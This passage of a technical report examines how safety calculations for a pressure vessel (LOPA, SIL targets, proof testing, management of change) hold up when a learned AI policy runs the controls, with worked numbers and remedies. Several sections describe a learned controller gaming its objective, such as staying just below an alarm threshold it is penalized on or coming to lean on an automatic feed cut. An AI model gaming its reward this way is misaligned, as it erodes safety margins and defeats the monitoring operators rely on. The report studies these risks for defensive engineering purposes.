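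The same rule of three applies to simulated runs. If a policy handles 3,000 simulated upsets without a dangerous move, the bound is 0.001 events per upset, or 0.01 a year for a plant with ten upsets a year. Engineers can repeat the tests after every retraining, so they don't have to wait for years of operating data on each new policy.

The result holds only for upsets like the simulated ones. Suppose that 2% of the vessel's real upsets are of a kind the simulator leaves out, and that the policy handles half of those badly:

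$$10 \times (0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.5) = 0.11 \text{ events a year}$$

Nine-tenths of the assumed frequency of hazardous events started by the controller comes from upsets that nobody simulated, and running another million tests would not reduce that part. The test runs also have to differ from those used in training, or they mostly measure how well the policy handles runs it was trained on.

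Bridges and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about calculated risks in general. Nuclear operators had to show that each reactor would melt down no more than once in a million years. By the paper's rough count, there were at least five meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, more than 500 times the permitted rate.

### Assuming that the worst action will happen

Another approach is to assume that the controller will take the most damaging action it can, and to check only whether the protection holds, without estimating a frequency. Security engineers do this because a deliberate attack has no failure rate. Idaho National Laboratory calls its version consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment for the SIS since 2016. The frequency of a learned controller's mistakes is as hard to estimate as the frequency of attacks, even though the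 controller is not an attacker.

On the example vessel, the worst action the controller can take is to close the outlet and fully open the feed. If the feed valve can pass 50% more gas than normal, the pressure rises by 9 bar a minute, so it takes 20 seconds to go from 30 to 33 bar. The usual rule of thumb is that the SIF must respond within half that time. A SIF that takes 10 seconds just meets this limit, whatever pressure the controller was holding beforehand.

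The relief valve needs the same check. If its designers sized it for only 125% of the normal feed, the pressure keeps rising even after the valve opens. The valve then fails every time in this scenario, but LOPA would still count it as failing once in 100 demands, even if the 0.1 were refined. With the SIF as the only effective safeguard, one such event in 50 would rupture the vessel, instead of one in 5,000.

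The approach covers faults, mistakes and harmful objectives, and retraining doesn't affect it unless the controller gains control of more equipment. But it can't determine a safety integrity level (SIL) by itself, because the SIL also depends on how often the hazardous event happens. Even with a relief valve of the right size, a one in 5,000 chance of rupture per event is acceptable if the event happens once in ten years, but not if it happens every month.

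Engineers can close part of this gap with the PFH method, which in effect assumes a demand is always present. The example SIF fails 0.04 times a year, so the vessel would rupture once in 2,500 years. To meet the company's limit under any controller, the SIF would have to be four times as reliable. This is expensive if the controller is rarely wrong. On a plant with many scenarios, some of the worst actions will be so unlikely that protecting against them wastes money.

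The two methods work best together. Assuming the worst action shows whether the SIF is fast enough and the relief valve large enough, without any estimate of the controller's quality. Deciding how reliable the SIF and valve must be still requires a frequency. For a new policy, one hazardous event a year is easier to defend than 0.1, because three years without one are enough to support it. In either case, the demands that come from running close to the trip need a separate row.

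### One policy that moves many loops

LOPA treats each control loop as a separate cause. This is roughly right for conventional loops, since most failures are in a sensor or valve that belongs to one loop. A learned policy may set ten loops at once, and a wrong estimate of the plant's state can affect all of them in the same minute.

Suppose the ten loops serve ten vessels, each with its own SIF that fails on one demand in 50. If one bad decision raises the pressure in all ten, the chance that at least one SIF fails is

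$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 0.18$$

Ten events cause the same average number of SIF failures whether they happen separately or together. But when all ten happen together, two or more SIFs will fail about one time in 60, and the relief valves on the affected vessels will discharge to the flare at the same time. A flare sized for one vessel at a time may be too small. The operators would also face ten alarms at once, so any credit for their response becomes doubtful.

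Several loops can also threaten the same vessel, and engineers disagree about how to count them. If failure of any one of ten loops could raise the pressure, adding ten LOPA rows of 0.1 a year gives one demand a year, which may move the SIF towards high-demand mode. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* questions such sums. It suggests that companies might relax the rule where the loops share a logic solver, because the solver keeps working in 99 of 100 loop failures. It also compares the sum with a fault tree that counts the solver once.

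The shared solver alone can't justify much of a reduction. Counting it once instead of ten times gives

$$10 \times 0.099 + 0.001 = 0.991 \text{ a year}$$

which is less than 1% below the simple sum. If one demand a year looks unrealistic, the likelier explanation is that 0.1 is too high for each loop.

A learned policy changes this calculation, because the shared part may fail much more often. Suppose each loop's hardware fails 0.05 times a year and the policy makes a dangerous move 0.05 times a year. Ten rows of 0.1 again add up to 1, but the correct total is

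$$10 \times 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55 \text{ a year}$$

The simple sum overstates the frequency by about 80% and does not show the worst event, in which all ten loops raise the pressure at the same time. The policy therefore needs its own row, listing the pressure rise that all its loops can cause together.

That row can't include the policy as a safeguard. A controller that closes the outlet because it has misjudged the pressure will go on misjudging it, so the chance that it fails to correct the error is close to 1. A backup computer running the same policy doesn't help, since it would also close the outlet. Kenexis makes a similar point about conventional control systems, where the standby controller takes over only if the primary one detects its own fault.

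Under clause 9.3.4, when the BPCS starts the event, a company may still claim one other protection layer in the same BPCS, for a risk reduction of no more than ten. Kenexis advises that the two use separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves, and share only the central processor. It calculates from fault trees that two such layers can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000.

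Beedle's vessel shows how a learned policy can use up this allowance. When the level loop fails, a separate pressure loop could still vent the vessel. A strict LOPA gives the pressure loop no credit, so the trip needs a PFDavg of 0.0083 (SIL 2). Beedle argues that separate input and output cards make the loops independent enough to credit the pressure loop with a factor of ten, which raises the required PFDavg to 0.033 (SIL 1).

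If one policy sets the targets for both loops, the loops are no longer independent, even on separate cards, because a single misjudgment can overfill the vessel and keep the vent closed. The trip then needs SIL 2 again. The company can keep the credit if the vent opens at a fixed pressure under simple logic that the policy can't change.

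## How to keep the safety calculation valid under a learned controller

The safety calculation for the example vessel depends on how the plant runs. The designers assumed 0.1 demands a year, yearly proof tests that find every fault, and a safety transmitter that the controller doesn't use. To meet the company's limit on ruptures, the SIF may miss at most 0.01 demands a year. With the full formula for hazardous events, the vessel reaches that limit at about 0.6 demands a year. In the earlier model, with a standard deviation of 1 bar and ten upsets a year, demands reach that rate at an average pressure of 25.2 bar. The calculation therefore implies a maximum average operating pressure, although no drawing shows it.

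That maximum drops if another assumption fails. Real proof tests miss some faults, and Yokogawa adds a term for the faults that stay hidden until someone replaces the equipment:

$$\text{PFDavg} = \tfrac{1}{2}C\lambda\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-C)\lambda T$$

Here $C$ is the share of dangerous faults that the test finds and $T$ is the lifetime of the SIF. If the vessel's test finds 90% of these faults and the SIF stays in service for 20 years, PFDavg is 0.018 + 0.040 = 0.058, almost three times the original 0.02. The vessel can then tolerate only about 0.4 demands a year. Late tests also raise PFDavg. Yokogawa counts a test as missed if it is overdue by more than 10% of the interval.

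### What operators have to track

The second edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to check such assumptions throughout operation. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, quotes clause 16.2.9, under which operators must analyze any difference between the expected and actual behavior of the SIS. They have to monitor:

- the demand rate on each SIF and the causes of the demands
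- the actions people take after a demand
- equipment failures, including those that appear in normal operation
- the causes and frequency of spurious trips
- failures of compensating measures, the safeguards that stand in for a faulty SIF

Clause 5.2.5 requires a comparison with the original risk analysis. If the demand rate is higher than the analysis assumed, the plant may need better control, simulator training for operators or a more reliable interlock, according to *Does Your Existing SIS Get the Job Done?* (Chemical Processing, 2018).

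Grone, who works for Schneider Electric's safety services business, describes a refinery heater whose designers expected low fuel gas pressure to trip it about once in 30 years. After budget cuts, the plant replaced a gas filter once a year instead of once a quarter. The filter clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. If the designers had been right, the chance of this many trips would have been about one in a million. Technicians tested the safety instrumented system on schedule throughout, but nobody compared the trips with the designers' assumption until an auditor asked why maintenance kept replacing the filter.

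Grone says the higher demand rate raised the heater's required level from SIL 1 to SIL 3, which is possible but uncertain. Going from one demand in 30 years to one a year divides the permitted PFDavg by 30, which leads to SIL 3 only if the original requirement was already below 0.03. His revised calculation also writes one demand a year as 0.1. The case still closely parallels that of a learned controller, because a change outside the SIS invalidated the SIS's safety calculation.

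Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, list demand rates among the design assumptions that must reach the people who run the plant. They note that the documents sometimes conflict, for example when the maintenance system gives a different test interval from the safety analysis. The people who train a learned controller also need these figures, because they can't design a reward or constraint to respect the limit of 0.6 demands a year if they have never seen it.

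### How slowly demands reveal a problem

If demands come at random at a rate of $r$ per year, the chance of at least two in one year is

$$1 - e^{-r}(1 + r)$$

| True demand rate | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least two | Average wait for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year (assumed) | 10% | 0.5% | 20 years |
| 0.26 a year (25 bar) | 23% | 3% | 8 years |
| 2.2 a year (25.5 bar) | 89% | 65% | 11 months |
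| 17.8 a year (26 bar) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 6 weeks |

One demand in a year is weak evidence against an assumed rate of 0.1 per year, since it would happen by chance about one year in ten. Two demands are strong evidence, but by then the plant has relied on the SIF twice. If the PFDavg is 0.02, there is about a 4% chance that the SIF failed at least once.

However, two demands in a year don't show that the vessel exceeds its risk limit. At an average of exactly 0.6 demands a year, two or more would still occur in 12% of years, and three or more in 2%. Two demands should therefore start an investigation of the cause, while three justify lowering the pressure before the investigation is finished.

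On a large plant, chance alone will sometimes produce two demands on the same SIF in a year. If 100 SIFs each have a true demand rate of 0.1 a year, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them has at least two demands in a given year. The cause of the demands therefore matters more than their number, and two demands on a SIF whose variable the learned controller moves are much more suspicious than two on a SIF on an unrelated tank.

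The table also shows that a moderate increase in the demand rate is hard to detect by counting demands. At 25 bar, the rate is 2.6 times the assumed one, but 97% of years have fewer than two demands. If the company retrains the controller every quarter, about 30 versions will run, on average, before the second demand occurs.

### Earlier signals

Pressures below the trip setting provide evidence much sooner. In the same model, one month of operation gives these averages:

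| Signal in one month | 24 bar | 25 bar | 26 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes above 28 bar | 1.4 | 59 | 1,000 |
| Alarms at 28 bar | 1.5 | 49 | 590 |
| Demands at 30 bar | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1.5 |

A move from 24 to 25 bar would take years to show in the demand count but only days to show in the alarm count. Emerson recommends plotting the two counts together as a quick screen. Raising the alarm setting lowers the alarm count even when the pressure hasn't changed, so the plant should count crossings of a fixed pressure instead.

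Neither signal reveals a smooth controller that stays at 27.9 bar, so the plant also needs to record the average pressure. On the vessel in the table, one day of data gives the average to within about 0.1 bar. The average is the simplest signal and probably the most useful, but it gives no information about upsets.

Engineers can also extrapolate from the peaks. Suppose the pressure crosses the alarm $N$ times a year and its peaks are on average $x$ bar above the alarm. If the peak heights follow an exponential distribution, the number that reach a trip $d$ bar above the alarm is

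$$N e^{-d/x}$$

| Average pressure | Alarms a year | Average peak above the alarm | Extrapolated demands | Demands in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bar | 18 | 0.244 bar | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| 25 bar | 580 | 0.305 bar | 0.8 | 0.26 |

The extrapolation is too low by a factor of five at 24 bar and too high by a factor of three at 25 bar. At 24 bar, upsets cause nearly all the demands, but small routine peaks determine the average peak height. At 25 bar, ordinary variation causes most of the demands, and its peaks become rarer with height faster than an exponential distribution predicts.

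Sorting the peaks by cause removes this error but leaves very few upsets. After a year with ten upsets, the estimate of their mean size could easily be 0.7 or 1.3 bar instead of the true 1 bar. With a 5-bar margin, those estimates give 0.008 and 0.21 demands a year from upsets, so extrapolated peaks are better for comparing one month with the next than for calculating a demand rate.

The plant's data records can introduce further errors. Emerson says that historians, the databases that store process readings, often compress the data, which loses detail. At 25 bar, the average excursion above 28 bar lasts 1.2 minutes, so a historian that keeps one reading every five minutes would record only about a quarter of them. Emerson prefers readings taken directly from the control or safety system.

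A signal also becomes less informative if the controller trains on it. A policy penalized for alarms may learn to stay at 27.9 bar, where alarms are few but upsets easily reach the trip. The safety team should keep at least one threshold out of training.

### When retraining counts as a change

Plants normally review modifications before making them, a procedure called management of change. In the United States, the federal process safety rule (29 CFR 1910.119) requires written procedures for changes to technology, equipment and procedures, except for replacements in kind, such as swapping a transmitter for an identical one.

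A retrained policy should be exempted as a like-for-like replacement only if tests show that it keeps the same margins and responds to upsets in the same way as the old policy. An identical transmitter is exempt because it behaves like the one it replaces. Retraining is meant to change behavior, even if the new policy has the same name, inputs and outputs and runs on the same computer.

In the IEC's SIS standard, clause 5.2.6.1.9 requires an impact analysis for a change to an existing SIS, and clause 5.2.7 is titled "SIS configuration management". But a learned controller belongs to the BPCS, so a company could retrain it many times without starting either procedure. The periodic assessment of a running SIS would examine the demand rate, but the standard sets no interval for it. Chemical Processing lists the extent of changes to the control system as one consideration in deciding when to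 do the assessment.

However, the demand rate is an input to the SIL calculation, so a change that can alter it should get a review wherever the software runs. On that basis, the common cases would be:

| Change | Replacement in kind? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Same network on a new computer | Yes, if timing is unchanged | Compare outputs |
| Retraining with the same limits and reward | Only if tests show the same behavior | Compare margins and responses to upsets |
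| New policy or reward | No | Recalculate the demand rate |
| Pressure limit raised from 28 to 28.5 bar | No | Recalculate the demand rate and response times |
| New input from a safety transmitter | No | Repeat the common-cause analysis |

Raising the limit is the easiest change to overlook because it may take one keystroke and no retraining. If the controller was running up to the old limit, the margin will shrink by the full half bar.

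Companies may not fully follow even the existing rules. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* reports that many organizations make limited use of their change procedures when they change the SIS itself. ABB sells safety services, but the claim is plausible. Ordinary control updates probably get even less attention.

Reviewing every update may also be impossible. Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, simulated a polymerization reactor whose controller updated its model after every two-hour batch. With an economic objective, the final product mass was 17 times that of the starting run by the eighth batch, or after 16 hours. At that rate of updating, the controller would change dozens of times between the meetings of a weekly approval committee.

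A practical alternative is to approve an operating range instead of each version of the controller. The review sets the highest average pressure, the highest feed rate, the permitted inputs and a set of simulated upsets that every version must pass. Updates within the range go live after automatic tests, while changes to the range need a full review. But two versions may hold the same pressure and still respond differently to an upset missing from the tests. For a safety instrumented function (SIF) with little margin, freezing the policy between reviews is safer.

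### Five remedies compared

Suppose that the learned controller would hold the example vessel at 25.5 bar if nothing stopped it. Each bar of pressure is worth €115,000 a year and each trip costs €200,000, as before. The remedies then compare as follows:

| Remedy | Demands a year | Output given up | Cost of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | None | €440,000 |
| Fixed limit at 25 bar | 0.26 | €58,000 | €52,000 |
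| Back-off calculated for 0.6 demands a year | 0.6 | €35,000 | €120,000 |
| Charge of €50 per minute above 28 bar | 0.26 | €58,000 | €52,000 |
| Automatic feed cut at 29 bar | 0.22 | €160,000 | €44,000 |
| More reliable SIF | 2.2 | None | €440,000, plus new equipment |

**A fixed limit** is the easiest remedy to check. Engineers program a maximum setpoint of 25 bar into conventional logic that the learned controller can't change. The limit fails if the control transmitter reads 0.5 bar low, because the true pressure is then 25.5 bar and the 2.2 demands return. It also fails if the pressure starts to vary more, because even a 10% rise in the standard deviation multiplies the crossings from ordinary variation. If the learned controller moves valves directly, there is no setpoint to limit, so the logic has to override the controller when the average pressure gets too high.

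**A calculated back-off** adapts to such changes. Engineers measure the standard deviation $s$, the number of upsets a year $U$ and their mean size $b$, then solve for the margin $m$ that gives the permitted demand rate:

$$n_0 e^{-m^2/2s^2} + U e^{-m/b} = 0.6$$

The margin is 4.8 bar when $s$ is 1 bar, 5.3 bar when $s$ is 1.1 bar, and 3.9 bar when $s$ is 0.8 bar. Reducing the margin from 4.8 to 3.9 bar is worth about €100,000 a year in extra output.

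This remedy fails when the data contain too few upsets. Suppose the controller reduces $s$ to 0.5 bar and the engineers estimate the mean upset at 0.7 bar when it is actually 1 bar. The formula then gives a margin of about 2.5 bar, and the vessel has 1.1 demands a year, almost twice the permitted rate. Tan and colleagues calculate their safety allowance from the model's estimate of its prediction uncertainty. This helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't cover rare faults that are missing from the data. A minimum margin that the formula can't reduce would limit the effect of such errors.

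**A charge for time near the trip setting** changes the controller's objective. At 25 bar, raising the pressure adds time above 28 bar at a rate of about 2,300 minutes per bar, so a charge of €50 per minute cancels the €115,000 gained per bar. The controller also gets far more feedback from about 700 charged minutes a year than from one trip every four years. But the charge is correct for only one product price. If the profit per bar doubles, the best pressure rises to about 25.2 bar and demands on the trip almost triple, to 0.7 a year.

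Garcia (2021), in *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, tested a charge of this kind on a simulated drum that separates vapor from liquid at 10 bar. The model in the controller came from simulation data, and the relief valve opened at 10.5 bar. Garcia combined the rises in temperature and pressure above their normal values into one index:

$$S = 1000\left(\frac{\Delta T}{25}\right)^2 + 3000\left(\frac{\Delta P}{10}\right)^2$$

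Values below normal count as zero. The controller's penalty rose steeply once $S$ passed 6, which corresponds to 10.45 bar at normal temperature. When the vapor outlet narrowed from 50% to 45% open, the controller reduced the heating and the pressure settled below the threshold. At 35%, $S$ passed 6 for a few seconds and the heating fell to zero, but the relief valve stayed shut. At 10%, the heating fell to zero, but the pressure kept rising and the relief valve opened.

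A charge therefore can't help once everything the controller can adjust has reached its limit. In the large upset, a lower starting pressure would have given more time. But the control objective in Garcia's experiment was to hold the temperature, so the experiment doesn't show whether a charge would also restrain a controller when higher pressure is more profitable.

**An automatic feed cut** uses simple, unlearned logic to reduce production before the SIF has to act. Suppose it halves the feed for ten minutes whenever the pressure reaches 29 bar, and that this stops nine rises in ten. The demand rate at 25.5 bar falls from 2.2 to 0.22 a year. But the logic would act about 115 times a year, and each cut costs roughly €1,400, for a total of about €160,000 a year. At 25 bar it would act only 18 times a year, so it works better as an addition to a fixed limit than as a replacement.

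The feed cut can't stop the fastest upsets. If the outlet is blocked, halving the feed makes the pressure take 20 seconds instead of 10 to rise from 29 to 30 bar, and the SIF still has to act. The cut also fails if it uses a transmitter that reads low or a feed valve that has stuck open. A controller trained with the feed cut in place may come to rely on it, as the drone policies relied on their safety filter. Penalizing the controller for each cut reduces the incentive to do so, and the number of cuts provides another early signal.

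### A stronger SIF instead of a larger margin

**Redesigning the SIF** makes each demand less dangerous without changing the demand rate. On the example vessel, a SIF four times as reliable would meet the company's limit at any demand rate, but more frequent testing would be cheaper. At 25.5 bar, testing four times a year instead of once would reduce missed trips from 0.024 to 0.009 a year, just within the limit of 0.01.

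More testing works only while the demand rate is under control. If a retrained policy raises the pressure to 26 bar, the SIF with quarterly tests misses about 0.03 demands a year, three times the limit, while the SIF with the lower failure rate still meets the limit.

Accepting a smaller margin is easiest to justify when extra output is valuable and trips are cheap and harmless. If a trip on the vessel cost €20,000 instead of €200,000, the fixed limit would cost €58,000 a year in lost output and save about €39,000 in trips. A company could reasonably spend the difference on better valves. A more reliable SIF also protects against failures unrelated to the margin, such as a learned controller closing the outlet by mistake, and it requires no estimate of how the controller's next version will behave.

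However, the margin provides more than reliability. A stronger SIF doesn't give the operator more time before the trip, make an alarm that sounds every day informative again or make restarts safer. The SIF may also need to be faster if the controller raises the feed as well as the pressure. A smaller margin also makes the company more dependent on its failure data. If the valve's true failure rate is three times the database figure, staff at a plant with one demand in 40 years have time to discover this through testing, but with two demands a year they may discover it from a missed trip.

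At the vessel's prices, a larger margin is also cheaper, because the fixed limit avoids almost €390,000 in trip costs and loses €58,000 in output. A stronger SIF makes more sense as a second step, for demands that remain after the company has set a sensible limit, or for processes such as flare systems where frequent demands are unavoidable.

### What the official guidance covers

Voluntary guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 supports several of these measures. The agencies recommend that plants set safe operating bounds, log what AI systems do, and define thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. They advise caution with AI that controls equipment directly, since problems can escalate before operators notice. They also recommend that plants add the new ways an AI system can fail to their existing functional safety procedures.

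The paper's recommendations on oversight and failsafe design don't cover demand rates, SILs or the separation of the SIS from the controller. A plant could follow them and still let the demand rate rise twentyfold, because a controller that runs profitably at 25.5 bar has not failed and may be within all its set limits.

CISA expects that, as plants gain experience, software safety thresholds can move from fixed values to anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behavior. This could make a loss of margin harder to detect, because a detector that learns what is normal from recent data will accept 25.5 bar after the plant has run there for a few months. Anomaly detection can supplement a fixed limit on the margin but shouldn't replace it.

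Falling back on conventional control also requires a lower setpoint. Suppose the learned controller holds 26.1 bar with a standard deviation of 0.8 bar, which gives 0.6 demands a year. If the conventional controller takes over at the same setpoint with a standard deviation of 1 bar, demands rise to about 26 a year. The fallback logic should therefore lower the setpoint to 25 bar as it hands over control.
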